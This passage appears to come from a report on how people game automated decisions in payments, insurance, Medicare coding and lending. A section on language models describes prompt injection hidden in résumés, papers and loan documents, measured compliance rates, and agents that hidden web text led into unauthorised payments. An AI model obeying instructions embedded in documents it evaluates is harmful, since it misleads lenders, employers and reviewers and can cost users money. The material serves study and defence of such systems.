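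The method alters one payment at a time, so it doesn't represent a thief who plans a series. He, Han and colleagues (2026) try to model such planning in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. From real fraud sequences at Ant International, they infer which choices fraudsters tend to make after a payment is approved or refused. They then generate new sequences that follow the same pattern and add them to a detector's training data. The team, several of whom work for Ant International, reports better detection than with other ways of generating frauds, both offline and in live use. But the model can learn only from frauds that someone eventually recognised, so it may not cover the most successful evasions.

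Ant International has also tested the system that looks up user, card and device histories, randomly assigning live payments to it or to older models between June and October 2026. Han and colleagues, who work for the company or were interns there, report an overall loss rate 37.9% lower than with the older decision-tree model. In the first half of the test, when the models only scored payments, the 0.5% that the new system ranked as most suspicious included 30% of the payments that turned out to be bad, compared with 7% for the older model. Blocking only that 0.5% would have let the other 70% of bad payments through. In the second half, when each model's scores decided which payments to stop, the value of card chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower as a share of sales. The test didn't separate evasion from other fraud.

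## Insurance quotes, claims and diagnosis codes

Insurers use one model to set the premium when a customer asks for a quote, and others to assess the photographs and invoices that arrive with a claim. In the United States, the government also uses a formula to calculate payments to private health insurers from patients' diagnoses. In each case, someone who supplies the inputs can gain by changing them. Researchers have measured the effect on US health payments across whole counties, but most figures on quotes and claims come from insurers' counts, opinion surveys and companies that sell fraud detection.

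### Changing the answers on a quote

A British driver looking for car insurance usually fills in an online form, often on a comparison website that sends the answers to many insurers at once. Each insurer's pricing model returns a premium within seconds, and the driver can change an answer and see the new price. Careful shoppers often ask for several quotes, so repeated requests look less odd than dozens of loan applications from one person would.

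An applicant learns more from a price than from a refusal. Suppose an insurer multiplies a basic premium by one factor for each answer. A driver is quoted £800, then £720 after changing only the stated occupation. The second occupation's factor is therefore 10% lower, and because the factors multiply, switching to it would cut the price by 10% whatever the driver's other answers were. A driver who only wants a cheaper policy doesn't need to work out the whole formula, since one false answer may save enough.

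According to Aviva (2022), a large British insurer, most of the fraudulent applications it detects come from people who change details about themselves or their driving history. They may falsely say that they keep the car in a garage overnight, or misstate their age, occupation or number of penalty points. A false address can also lower the price, because premiums vary by area. In "fronting", someone such as a parent claims to be the main driver of a car that a son or daughter mostly uses, and 17% of motorists admitted doing this. Insurance Times reports a survey by another company, The Green Insurer, in which 65% of the drivers who admitted stretching the truth had understated their mileage.

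An insurer can check past claims and driving records against industry databases. It is much harder to find out where a car is parked overnight or who usually drives it.

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, publishes the broadest count of false applications. According to its *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*, insurers stopped an estimated 684,800 fraudulent applications in 2024, 7.4% more than the year before. For 2025 the ABI reported a further rise of 24% and valued these applications at £1.8 billion, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. That implies about 849,000 applications in 2025, but the ABI has since revised some of its 2024 figures, possibly including the 684,800. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Aviva (2026), which stopped more than 105,000 fraudulent applications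 in 2025, credits its investment in analytics and investigators.

The ABI counts anyone who deliberately hid or misstated something important for financial gain, including people who lied once without testing how the price would respond. Percayso Inform, a company that supplies data on insurance customers, found that more than a third of UK motorists changed five or more pieces of information while seeking a quote, according to Insurance Post's *Millions are multiple manipulators when seeking car insurance*. Insurance Post's *Scale of motor insurance quote manipulation laid bare* reports that the company analysed 360 million quotes from 2022 and 2023 and found a rise in manipulation of at least 20%. But a driver may change an answer without lying, for example to compare two cars or to see how much driving less next year would save.

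Insurers face the same difficulty when they try to block quote manipulation. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, considered one such case in its 2025 decision *DRN-5544859*. A driver, Mr A, asked the insurer LV for online quotes on 3 July 2024. Early the next day he changed the start date, lowered his estimated mileage and gave a different job title. He also corrected the spelling of his surname and the details of an earlier claim. After at least two more quotes, LV's system blocked him from getting any others.

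LV said it limited how many quotes a person could request in a set period and had rules about altered details. The ombudsman accepted that Mr A's changes, together with the type of car, had triggered the block, and found the block reasonable, though nobody established that he had lied. LV could no longer retrieve the data it had used, so it could not say exactly what had caused the refusal. By contrast, the European bank whose loan officers rescored applications had kept a record of every attempt.

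In an earlier Financial Ombudsman Service case, *DRN-4920870*, the insurer First Central refused a driver who it said had obtained more than 40 quotes. He put the number at about 30 and complained that his insurance should have cost about half what he eventually paid. The ombudsman thought he "could have altered" his answers to look for a lower price and rejected his complaint, again without proof that any answer was false. In both cases, the insurer defended itself by limiting queries and accepted the risk of turning away an honest customer.

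An insurer can check a driver's answers again after an accident, and UK law allows it to refuse the claim if the driver deliberately gave a false answer to get a cheap policy. A dishonest borrower, by contrast, has the money as soon as the lender approves the loan. Ghost brokers, who sell invalid or manipulated policies through social media, leave the risk of a refused claim with their customers. They keep the fee, while the customer, often a young driver, has no valid insurance and may not know it. Aviva identified 7% more policies sold by ghost brokers in 2025 than in 2024.

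### Photographs and invoices

When a driver reports damage through an insurer's app, software may handle most of the claim. An image model identifies the car's damaged parts and estimates how severe the damage is. Other software prices the repair, or compares a garage's invoice with the usual cost of parts and labour. A fraud model then scores the claim, and the insurer can pay small claims with low scores automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer.

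This process depends on the photographs being genuine. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that new image generators can fabricate the pictures of damage that insurers base payments on. Ordinary photo editing can be enough. In an example Allianz UK gave the Guardian in 2024, someone took a picture of a van from social media and added a crack to its bumper. The picture came with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000.

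An edited photograph that shows a false crack in a van would mislead a person as well as a model, unlike the altered pictures used in image research. To discover the fraud, an insurer needs evidence from outside the picture, such as an inspection of the van or an earlier copy of the photograph. Lenders have a similar problem with forged payslips.

Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-made images or manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, but gives no figure. The ABI's 2025 results don't list such claims separately. Most available figures come from estimates and surveys. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* repeats an estimate of US cases from Gen Re, which insures other insurers. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) covers a survey by Verisk, which sells data and fraud-detection tools to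 insurers.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 93,900 claims worth £1.34 billion, UK, 2025 | ABI, in Actuarial Post | Detected claims fraud of every kind |
| More than 18,400 claims worth £233 million, 2025 | Aviva, including its Direct Line brands | Suspected claims fraud of every kind |
| More than 80,000 cases in the US in 2025, up from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 | Gen Re, in Insurance Thought Leadership | A company's estimate of "AI-enhanced" fraud |
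| 99% of insurers | Verisk, in Insurance Thought Leadership | Insurers that have ever met manipulated or AI-altered documents |
| 36% of 1,000 US consumers | Verisk, in Claims Journal | People who would consider editing a claim image or document |

Only the first two rows count actual claims, and neither separates AI images from other frauds. The 99% figure doesn't show how often insurers see altered documents, since an insurer that has seen just one would answer yes. The 36% figure measures willingness, which ranged from 12% of baby boomers to 55% of Generation Z. In Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026), 76% of insurers also said that manipulated submissions had become more sophisticated. This is useful evidence of what claims staff believe, but they may not recognise the best fakes.

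VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), an audit by a commercial vendor, tried to trace nine widely quoted statistics to their original publications and could not verify four of them.

The ABI's totals don't show an obvious surge in faked images. Insurers detected 2.7% fewer fraudulent claims in 2025 than in 2024, although the value rose by 14%, to an average of £14,300 per claim. If image generators had led to many more small false claims and insurers had caught most of them, the number of cases should have risen. But these figures exclude undetected fraud, so the fall could also mean that more fakes got through. Detected travel frauds rose by 85% to 4,500. Aviva has seen travel claims with documents that fail close scrutiny, but it doesn't attribute the increase to AI.

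### A public formula for Medicare payments

Much better evidence comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In 2025, 55% of eligible members were in Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays a private insurer a sum for each member it covers. The others were in traditional Medicare, which mainly pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide.

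Sicker people cost more to cover, so Medicare's payment to a Medicare Advantage insurer depends on a risk score for each member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calculates the score as a weighted sum, with weights fitted by regression to past spending in traditional Medicare. Part of the score comes from characteristics such as age and sex, and the rest comes from diagnoses that doctors record as standard codes and insurers submit. CMS publishes the weights. It also reduces every Medicare Advantage score, currently by 5.9%, because these insurers tend to record more diagnoses.

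As an invented example, suppose that age and sex add 0.45 to a member's score, diabetes adds 0.15 and heart failure adds 0.35, and that Medicare pays $1,000 a month for a score of 1.

| Record | Score | Score after the 5.9% reduction | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and diabetes | 0.60 | 0.565 | $565 |
| The same, plus heart failure | 0.95 | 0.894 | $894 |

The extra code brings the insurer $329 a month, or about $3,950 a year, whether or not the member has heart failure.

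This formula is a sum that anyone can work out by hand, not an AI classifier, and it produces a payment instead of an approval or refusal. It is still useful for studying evasion because the rule is public, the insurers that gain from a higher score supply the diagnoses, and researchers can measure the effect across a population. Like a white-box attacker, the insurers know the rule, so they don't need any queries.

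Since there is no cut-off, researchers can't look for altered records clustered around one, as Berg and colleagues did at the European bank. They need to know what score the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. Comparing the average scores of people inside and outside traditional Medicare wouldn't show this, because one group may be healthier.

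Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying whole counties. A county's population doesn't become sicker when some residents move from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage, so its average score would not change if both systems recorded diagnoses in the same way. But if private insurers recorded scores 10% higher for the same people, and their share of the county grew from 20% to 40%, the average would rise from 1.02 to 1.04 times its level under traditional Medicare alone. From such changes between 2006 and 2011, Geruso and Layton estimated that private insurers' members had scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors had closer business ties, perhaps because an insurer needs doctors to record the codes.

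The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that private plan members' scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects a 10% difference for 2026. The 5.9% reduction lowers that to about 4% (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), which still costs Medicare $22 billion. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will overpay by $76 billion in total, mostly because people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans.

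The industry disputes these figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. That range compares with MedPAC's 10% if it applies before the 5.9% reduction, or with MedPAC's 4% if it applies after. Nobody can observe the same person in both systems at once, so any estimate depends on how researchers choose the comparison.

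MedPAC lists false diagnoses as one cause of the difference and private insurers' more thorough recording of real conditions as another. Even an accurate code can lead to an overpayment, because CMS fits the weights to traditional Medicare, where doctors don't record every condition. If the patients whose diabetes they do record are sicker than the average patient with diabetes, the weight for diabetes reflects those sicker patients' costs. An insurer that also records every mild case is then overpaid for each of those.

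CMS has responded by changing the formula. MedPAC estimates that the new version, phased in from 2024 to 2026, reduces the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points a year. One change gives all the diabetes categories the same weight. An insurer therefore no longer gains by choosing the most serious one, but this part of the score can't distinguish a mild case from a severe one.

CMS's uniform 5.9% reduction is less precise. In 2024, 16% of Medicare Advantage members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the reduction, so those plans were paid less than accurate scores would have earned them. Eight insurers had average scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. The reduction therefore penalises honest cases without removing the gain from exaggeration, as happens when a lender raises its cut-off.

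In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a health group that combines an insurer with medical practices, would pay $556 million to settle claims about diagnosis codes. The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018 Kaiser pressed doctors in California and Colorado to add diagnoses to patients' records after their visits, including conditions that the patients didn't have or that were unrelated to the visit. It also alleged that Kaiser searched past records for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted and asked doctors to add them. Bonuses allegedly depended partly on meeting targets for these additions. The settlement did not establish that Kaiser was liable.

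### A forecast about medical billing

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues predicted that financial incentives would lead to attacks on medical AI. They argued that insurers were already automating claims decisions and that healthcare providers already chose billing codes with payment in mind. If an insurer used a model to confirm a diagnosis from a scan before paying for treatment, a provider could profit by slightly altering the scan. In one of their illustrations, replacing a set of billing codes with another that describes much the same patient changes the decision from refusal to approval.

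The threat was technically plausible. In 2018, some of the same researchers had used small pixel changes to mislead models that read eye scans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In the 2019 article, the team considered how early regulators should act, since strict rules could delay useful systems. They suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine takes it, so that an insurer could later check whether anyone had altered the file.

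The argument about motive has held up well, but the Medicare evidence doesn't confirm a prediction, because Geruso and Layton's data end in 2011 and the conduct alleged against Kaiser ended before the article appeared. Both also concern a public formula, so nobody had to find a weakness in a trained model. Insurers have since received altered images, as one would expect from the article, but the reported cases mainly involve damaged cars and false documents that could also deceive a person.

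There appears to be no public case of a provider altering a medical image so that an insurer's model would misread it but a doctor would not. There also seems to be no documented case of someone using an algorithm to search an insurer's pricing model for the false answers that give the cheapest quote, or building a surrogate of an insurer's claims model to prepare a false claim. The drivers in the ombudsman cases changed their answers by hand, and may not have been manipulating quotes at all.

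Simpler methods may be enough, since a person who can invent a diagnosis or edit a crack into a photograph has little reason to calculate changes to individual pixels. Insurers might also fail to recognise a more technical attack. To do so, they would need the original input, the altered one and the model's output for each, or at least a full record of repeated submissions. LV, for example, had lost access to its quote data by the time Mr A's complaint was under review. The ABI's published categories, such as exaggerated losses and staged incidents, are based on the false story and not its effect on the software, so they would not separate out claims designed to mislead a model.

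## Altered documents and the models that read them

Payslips, bank statements and identity documents support what a loan applicant says, just as photographs and invoices support an insurance claim. Many lenders now use software to read the loan documents. An applicant who alters one can therefore set the value of a model input that the lender believes it has verified.

### From a payslip to a feature

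The borrower uploads a photograph or PDF of a document. Software identifies the type of document, turns the image into text and picks out the items the lender needs, such as the employer, pay and pay period from a payslip, or the name and date of birth from a driving licence. Another model may compare the licence photograph with a selfie. The software converts the extracted items into features and passes them to the scoring model.

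The applicant whom the invented lender refused had an income of 2,400 a month and debts of 30,000. Suppose this applicant uploads a payslip for 1,108 a fortnight. The software multiplies by 26, divides by 12 and records a monthly income of 2,401. If the payslip shows 1,708 instead, the software records 3,701, and the scorecard's estimated probability of repayment rises from 56% to 81%, which is enough for approval.

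Payslip checks do less to deter false income claims when forgery is easy. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026), US mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak says that people can now alter a bank statement with a chatbot, which used to require a graphic designer. He has also seen borrowers generate false loan estimates and show them to brokers as proof of a better offer elsewhere.

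Some lenders also use software to look for forgeries. Ocrolus, which sells document analysis to mortgage lenders, checks whether the figures on a page add up, whether the file carries traces of an editing program or AI tool, and whether the image contains small edits that a tired reviewer could miss. The software then gives the document a score, but a high score doesn't prove fraud. Rebecca Seward, a vice president at the company, gives the example of a borrower who crosses out an account number for privacy.

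It is hard to say how many lenders depend on such software. In research by the credit bureau Experian, 72% of Australian lenders used AI in underwriting (Martin, 2026, *Australian lenders race to adopt AI*), but underwriting covers much more than reading documents.

### What "used AI" means in the Australian survey

In October 2026 several Australian outlets reported that nearly one in five people had used AI on home loan documents. The figure comes from PureProfile's online survey of 1,018 people for OurTop10, a research platform. Eighteen per cent, or about 183 people, said they had used AI to create or alter such documents.

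The headline of Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) overstates the survey's findings. As the article acknowledges, they don't separate people who prepared truthful documents from those who falsified them. Someone could answer yes after inventing a salary, or after asking a chatbot to draft an employment letter that the employer then checked and signed. The share who forged documents could also be higher than the 18% who answered yes, because some forgers would presumably not admit it.

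Reports also differ on who answered the survey. Information Age describes the respondents as borrowers, while Martin (2026), in *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*, describes a nationally representative sample. A national sample would include people who have never applied for a mortgage, so the share among borrowers would be higher than 18%.

Bank statements were the most common answer, at 10%, followed by employment documents at 9% and payslips or other proof of income at 6%. Three percent had used AI on a rival lender's rate offer. People could choose more than one answer.

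The age figures are hard to reconcile with the total. The survey reportedly found that 56% of Gen Z and 36% of Millennials had used AI in this way. If Gen Z made up a fifth of the sample and Millennials a quarter, which would be normal for Australian adults, those two groups alone would bring the overall figure to 20%. Either the sample had a smaller share of young people or the percentages don't all describe the same group.

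*Borrowers cautious about using AI for mortgages* (Broker Daily, 2025) reports research by the broker Mortgage Choice in which only 27% of Australians used AI for any task related to property or home loans, and they were less willing to use it in the later stages of getting a loan. Use may have grown since. *AI is becoming buyers' go-to loan research tool despite trust gap* (Barnes, 2026) reports that 58% of prospective buyers used AI to research their options, but this group is not typical of the country.

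Untrue applications were common long before these tools. SBS's *One-third of Australians don't tell the whole truth on mortgage applications* describes an older survey by the investment bank UBS, in which only 55% of respondents with a mortgage from ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, said their application was completely factual and accurate. The OurTop10 survey has no comparable figure from before AI, so it can't show whether AI has led more people to forge documents or made forgery easier for people already doing it.

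### "Nearing on impossible"

Richard Atkinson, Experian's head of fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand, gave the most quoted warning about these documents. He said that identifying the fraud through manual review was "nearing on impossible". The headline of Tchetchenian (2026), *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*, omits the reference to manual review, so it could be read as covering every method of detection.

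Experian sells fraud detection and identity checks to lenders, so it gains if they lose confidence in manual review. Atkinson may still be right, and the company probably sees more forged documents than most banks do. He also said that the forgeries improved when a new image generator was released in November 2025. Experian could notice this only by catching some of the improved forgeries, which fits the narrower claim better than the headline.

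Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, announced in August 2026 that data from ten banks pointed to coordinated mortgage fraud, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It referred brokers, accountants and lawyers to other authorities. Martin cites a reported estimate of about A$4 billion for the exposure of the five biggest lenders. These figures don't separate AI-made documents from ordinary forgeries, or from fraud that relied on a corrupt professional, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

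Lee (2026), in *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk*, uses a prosecuted US case to illustrate how much easier false documents have become to make. The case has the same limitation, because the crimes took place earlier in the decade, before current AI tools existed, so it is evidence that people could commit mortgage fraud without them.

Executives of two Australian broker groups advise brokers to check information at its source rather than rely on documents from clients or on lenders' technology (Martin, 2026, *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*).

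### Is forgery evasion?

A forged payslip meets the broad definition of an evasion attack. Research on images often uses a narrower definition, in which evasion exploits a model's mistakes. The next table applies the narrower definition to the fortnightly payslip.

| Document | Pay a person would read | Pay the software records | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payslip | 1,108 | 1,108 | Nothing |
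| Forged payslip | 1,708 | 1,708 | The document is false |
| Payslip altered so that software misreads it | 1,108 | 1,708 | The software has made a mistake |

Better reading software wouldn't help with the forged payslip, because the software already reads it correctly. Better software would help in the last case, and so would having an employee look at the page.

The distinction is less clear when the lender also runs a forgery detector. The detector is meant to tell real documents from false ones, so it makes an error whenever it passes a forgery. A single forged payslip can therefore give the scorecard false information and also evade the detector in the narrow sense.

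An applicant profile generated to score well is harder to classify. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026), a trade-press article, warns of invented borrowers with matching identity papers, job histories and financial behaviour, all designed to satisfy underwriting models until the lender pays out. Suppose such a profile lists an income of 5,000 a month and debts of 10,000, and the hypothetical lender's model gives it a score of 4.2, a repayment probability of 98.5%. Real people with those figures may well deserve that score, but nobody behind this profile intends to repay. The profile is a forgery against the credit model, even though its designer chose every figure to suit the model.

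Against the fraud model, the same profile looks more like evasion. According to PYMNTS, fraud models look for anomalies, and these borrowers are built to be statistically ordinary. The profile exploits a model that treats ordinary applicants as honest. The profile's designer might also find a combination of features that the credit model overrates, perhaps because its training data included few such borrowers. Real applicants with that combination would default more often than predicted, so the credit model would have a flaw too.

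A lender can tell false information from a model error by asking whether a truthful applicant with the same record would deserve the same decision. If so, the lender needs better evidence, as it does when applicants understate their debts. If not, it needs to correct the model. A generated profile can require both better evidence and a corrected model.

### Instructions inside a document

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, add a risk that scorecards don't have. A scorecard's income field holds only a number, but a language model receives applications as text, and the lender's instructions and the applicant's documents may reach it as one long passage. The model sometimes fails to distinguish the instructions from the evidence.

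Prompt injection is text, usually hidden from human readers, that is placed in a document so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that in grant screening the applicant writes the document the model judges. The same is true of some loan papers and claim forms. Prompt injection is evasion in the narrow sense, since every fact in the document may be true and a person who noticed the instruction would ignore it.

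How a lender presents an application to the model affects the risk. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a fairness study, had language models approve or deny mortgages from a short list of items such as income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Applicants can't write sentences in those fields, but they have far more room to add text when a model reads whole bank statements or letters.

Some injected text states false facts or rules instead of giving orders. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) presents 111 test cases based on this idea. In one, false information about a refund policy raises the payment for a damaged item from $899.99 to $1,074.99. This kind of attack has features of both forgery and injection. The text is false, like a forged payslip, but it works only if the model accepts a customer's claims about the company's own rules.

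### How often models comply

Most measurements come from hiring, where a model reads a résumé and decides whether to shortlist the candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on invented résumés. Without safeguards, compliance with instructions embedded in the résumés reached about 96%. Safeguards reduced it to below 6%. The safeguards included a warning to treat the résumé as evidence, not instructions, and formatting that marked the candidate's text.

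The improvement varied by model. The warning alone prevented every observed attack on one model, while another kept complying even when the candidate's text was marked. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the low figures don't measure how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who adapted to them.

Roy and colleagues also tested a threat closer to the case of the European bank's loan officers, in which an employee asks the model to waive a mandatory requirement that the employee has no authority to waive. The models complied in 65% of cases when they weren't told who could change the rules. Explicit permissions lowered this to 6%, and marking the employee's text lowered it further, to about 1%.

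The results also suggest that a reviewer shouldn't rely on the model's explanation. In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, an attack reversed the original decision, and in all 93 the justification contained a new fault. In one example, the model first found that a candidate fell short of a requirement, then recorded it as met after the attack. A lender's employee who read only the summary might see an approval with reasons that appear to support it.

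*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences between models. Attacks on rankings of equally good candidates succeeded about 86% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and, depending on the kind of text, between 7% and 60% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. When the pool contained both strong and weak candidates, the most effective attack moved weak ones up by 6.5 places on average on DeepSeek-V3.2 and strong ones by only 2, partly because strong candidates had less room to rise. This would matter to a lender, whose losses come mainly from weak applicants.

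*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models on résumés and found that some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Defensive instructions lowered the average success rate by 2.5 to 12 percentage points for two of the models. These instructions helped much less than the safeguards Roy and colleagues used.

An attack's success also depends on the task the model is doing. In *LongPIBench* (2026), every reported attack on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded when the model was reviewing research papers. When it was summarising emails, most of the attacks succeeded 20% to 25% of the time, though the strongest reached 70%. Results from small models like this one are a poor guide to the most capable systems now on sale.

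A high success rate can also mean little if the model would have given the desired answer without the attack. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections raised acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an injected request for praise raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. An attacker would have more to gain from a lender's model that refuses a large share of applicants, so these results may understate the effect on lending.

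### Hidden instructions in real documents

The best-known real case involves research papers. Academics review each other's papers before publication, and some now ask a language model for help. *Publish to Perish* (2025) dates the discovery of hidden instructions to these models in papers on the preprint site arXiv to June 2025. The following month, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) catalogued them. Ten of the listed papers contained only an instruction to give a positive review, and at least three contained longer directions on which strengths to praise. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR now classes such instructions as research misconduct.

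Job applicants have also used prompt injection, on a larger scale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company that employs one of the researchers. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, and they estimate that 86% of those flags are correct.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden skills, experience or other qualifications but no instructions. The separate rates for the study's two datasets imply about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or 7 in every 10,000. Candidates were already hiding qualifications in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, presumably to influence keyword searches. A hidden skill sets the value of a feature, as a false income does, and it works on software much simpler than a language model.

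The data do not clearly support the description in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* of a quickly accelerating trend. In the longer of the two datasets, the flagged share of résumés rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other, the number of flagged résumés kept growing because applications did. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

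Prompt injections found on the open web may be weaker than those designed for experiments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports about 15,300 of them. In 5,200 tests with 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%, and smaller models were the most vulnerable.

People have also tried prompt injection in court. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing by the law firm Kilpatrick, reports that a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers in May 2026 over hidden text in a petition. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) records a sanction for a similar attempt, even though the court doesn't use AI.

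Confirmed attacks on lenders or insurers are hard to find. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes the nearest financial example, two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler in which hidden text on websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments. The agents were acting for the people who lost money, and no credit application was involved. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates an attack on a mock banking app. The loan example from FinBox, which sells lending software and publishes a newsletter, is hypothetical.

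Real attempts may have gone unnoticed or unreported. A lender that keeps only the extracted figures and the decision would have no record of an injected instruction. Lenders can limit the damage by letting the language model extract figures but not approve loans. An injected instruction could then still produce a false income figure, but it couldn't waive a requirement or release the money. An employee could catch the false figure by comparing it with the visible page.

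## A field experiment in Kenya on people who game a score

Job applicants, loan officers and drivers adjust what they submit once they have some idea of what the software rewards. An institution can allow for this when it chooses its decision rule. The study of such rules, called strategic classification, is mostly theoretical, but researchers in Kenya measured how readily people change their behaviour to improve a score, designed a rule around the results and used it to set real payments.

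### Choosing a rule that people will react to

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game in which an email provider chooses a filter and a spammer then writes messages with that filter in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same order of play to decisions about people, in areas such as employment and education. The institution sets a rule, and each person may then spend money or effort to change their features. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features, so it has to choose a rule that still works after people react to it.

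If x stands for a person's true features and x′ for the ones they submit, the person's best response is:

x* = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is what the resulting decision is worth to the person, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′. When the rule is a cut-off, the person changes their features only if approval is worth more than the cost of reaching the cut-off, and then only by enough to reach it.

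Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 50, and approval is worth the effort of adding up to 10 points but no more. With a cut-off of 50, everyone with a true score from 40 to 49 can add enough points to get approved. With a cut-off of 60, those applicants give up, because the best of them can reach only 59. Applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 add the points they need, and the lender approves exactly the people it wanted.

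This works only if everyone who needs extra points can and will add them. Some people can't, perhaps because the lender verifies their income, and others refuse to lie. Suppose there are ten applicants at each whole score from 40 to 59, and only half of those at each score will add points.

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants approved | Qualified applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 |
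| 60 | 0 | 50 |

The lender makes 50 mistakes with any of these cut-offs. Raising the cut-off replaces bad loans with refusals of honest applicants. With a cut-off of 60, the lender refuses an honest applicant with a true score of 55 but lends to an equally risky one who exaggerates.

With many features, even calculating the best rule is difficult. Hardt and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case, but they found efficient methods for certain kinds of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a locally best rule can be just as impractical. A rule is locally best if no small adjustment would improve it. The proof relies on a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

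### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers learn what raises their limits, and some fraudsters have studied the scores more systematically. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out how a lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day.

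Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) described their experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and updated the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls, the number of texts and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead offered challenges, in which it predicted something about each person from their phone use, such as their income, and paid them according to the prediction. The maximum payment per challenge was eventually 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10. Average weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $5.

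Participants received a new challenge each week. In control weeks, they got a flat payment regardless of how they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks, a "simple" challenge rewarded one behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings for every incoming call. In the last part of the study, a "complex" challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings if, for instance, the app predicted that the participant was a high earner.

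### The cost of changing a habit

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They randomly varied the reward, and sometimes charged participants for a behaviour instead of paying for it. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square:

cost = ½ × c × (x′ − x)²

A rule that pays β for each unit makes one more unit worthwhile until its cost, c × (x′ − x), equals β. The best response is therefore:

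x* = x + β/c

People change their behavior more when c is lower. The table gives some of the estimates and the response the formula predicts to a reward of one US cent (about one shilling at the time) per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted weekly increase for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
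| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

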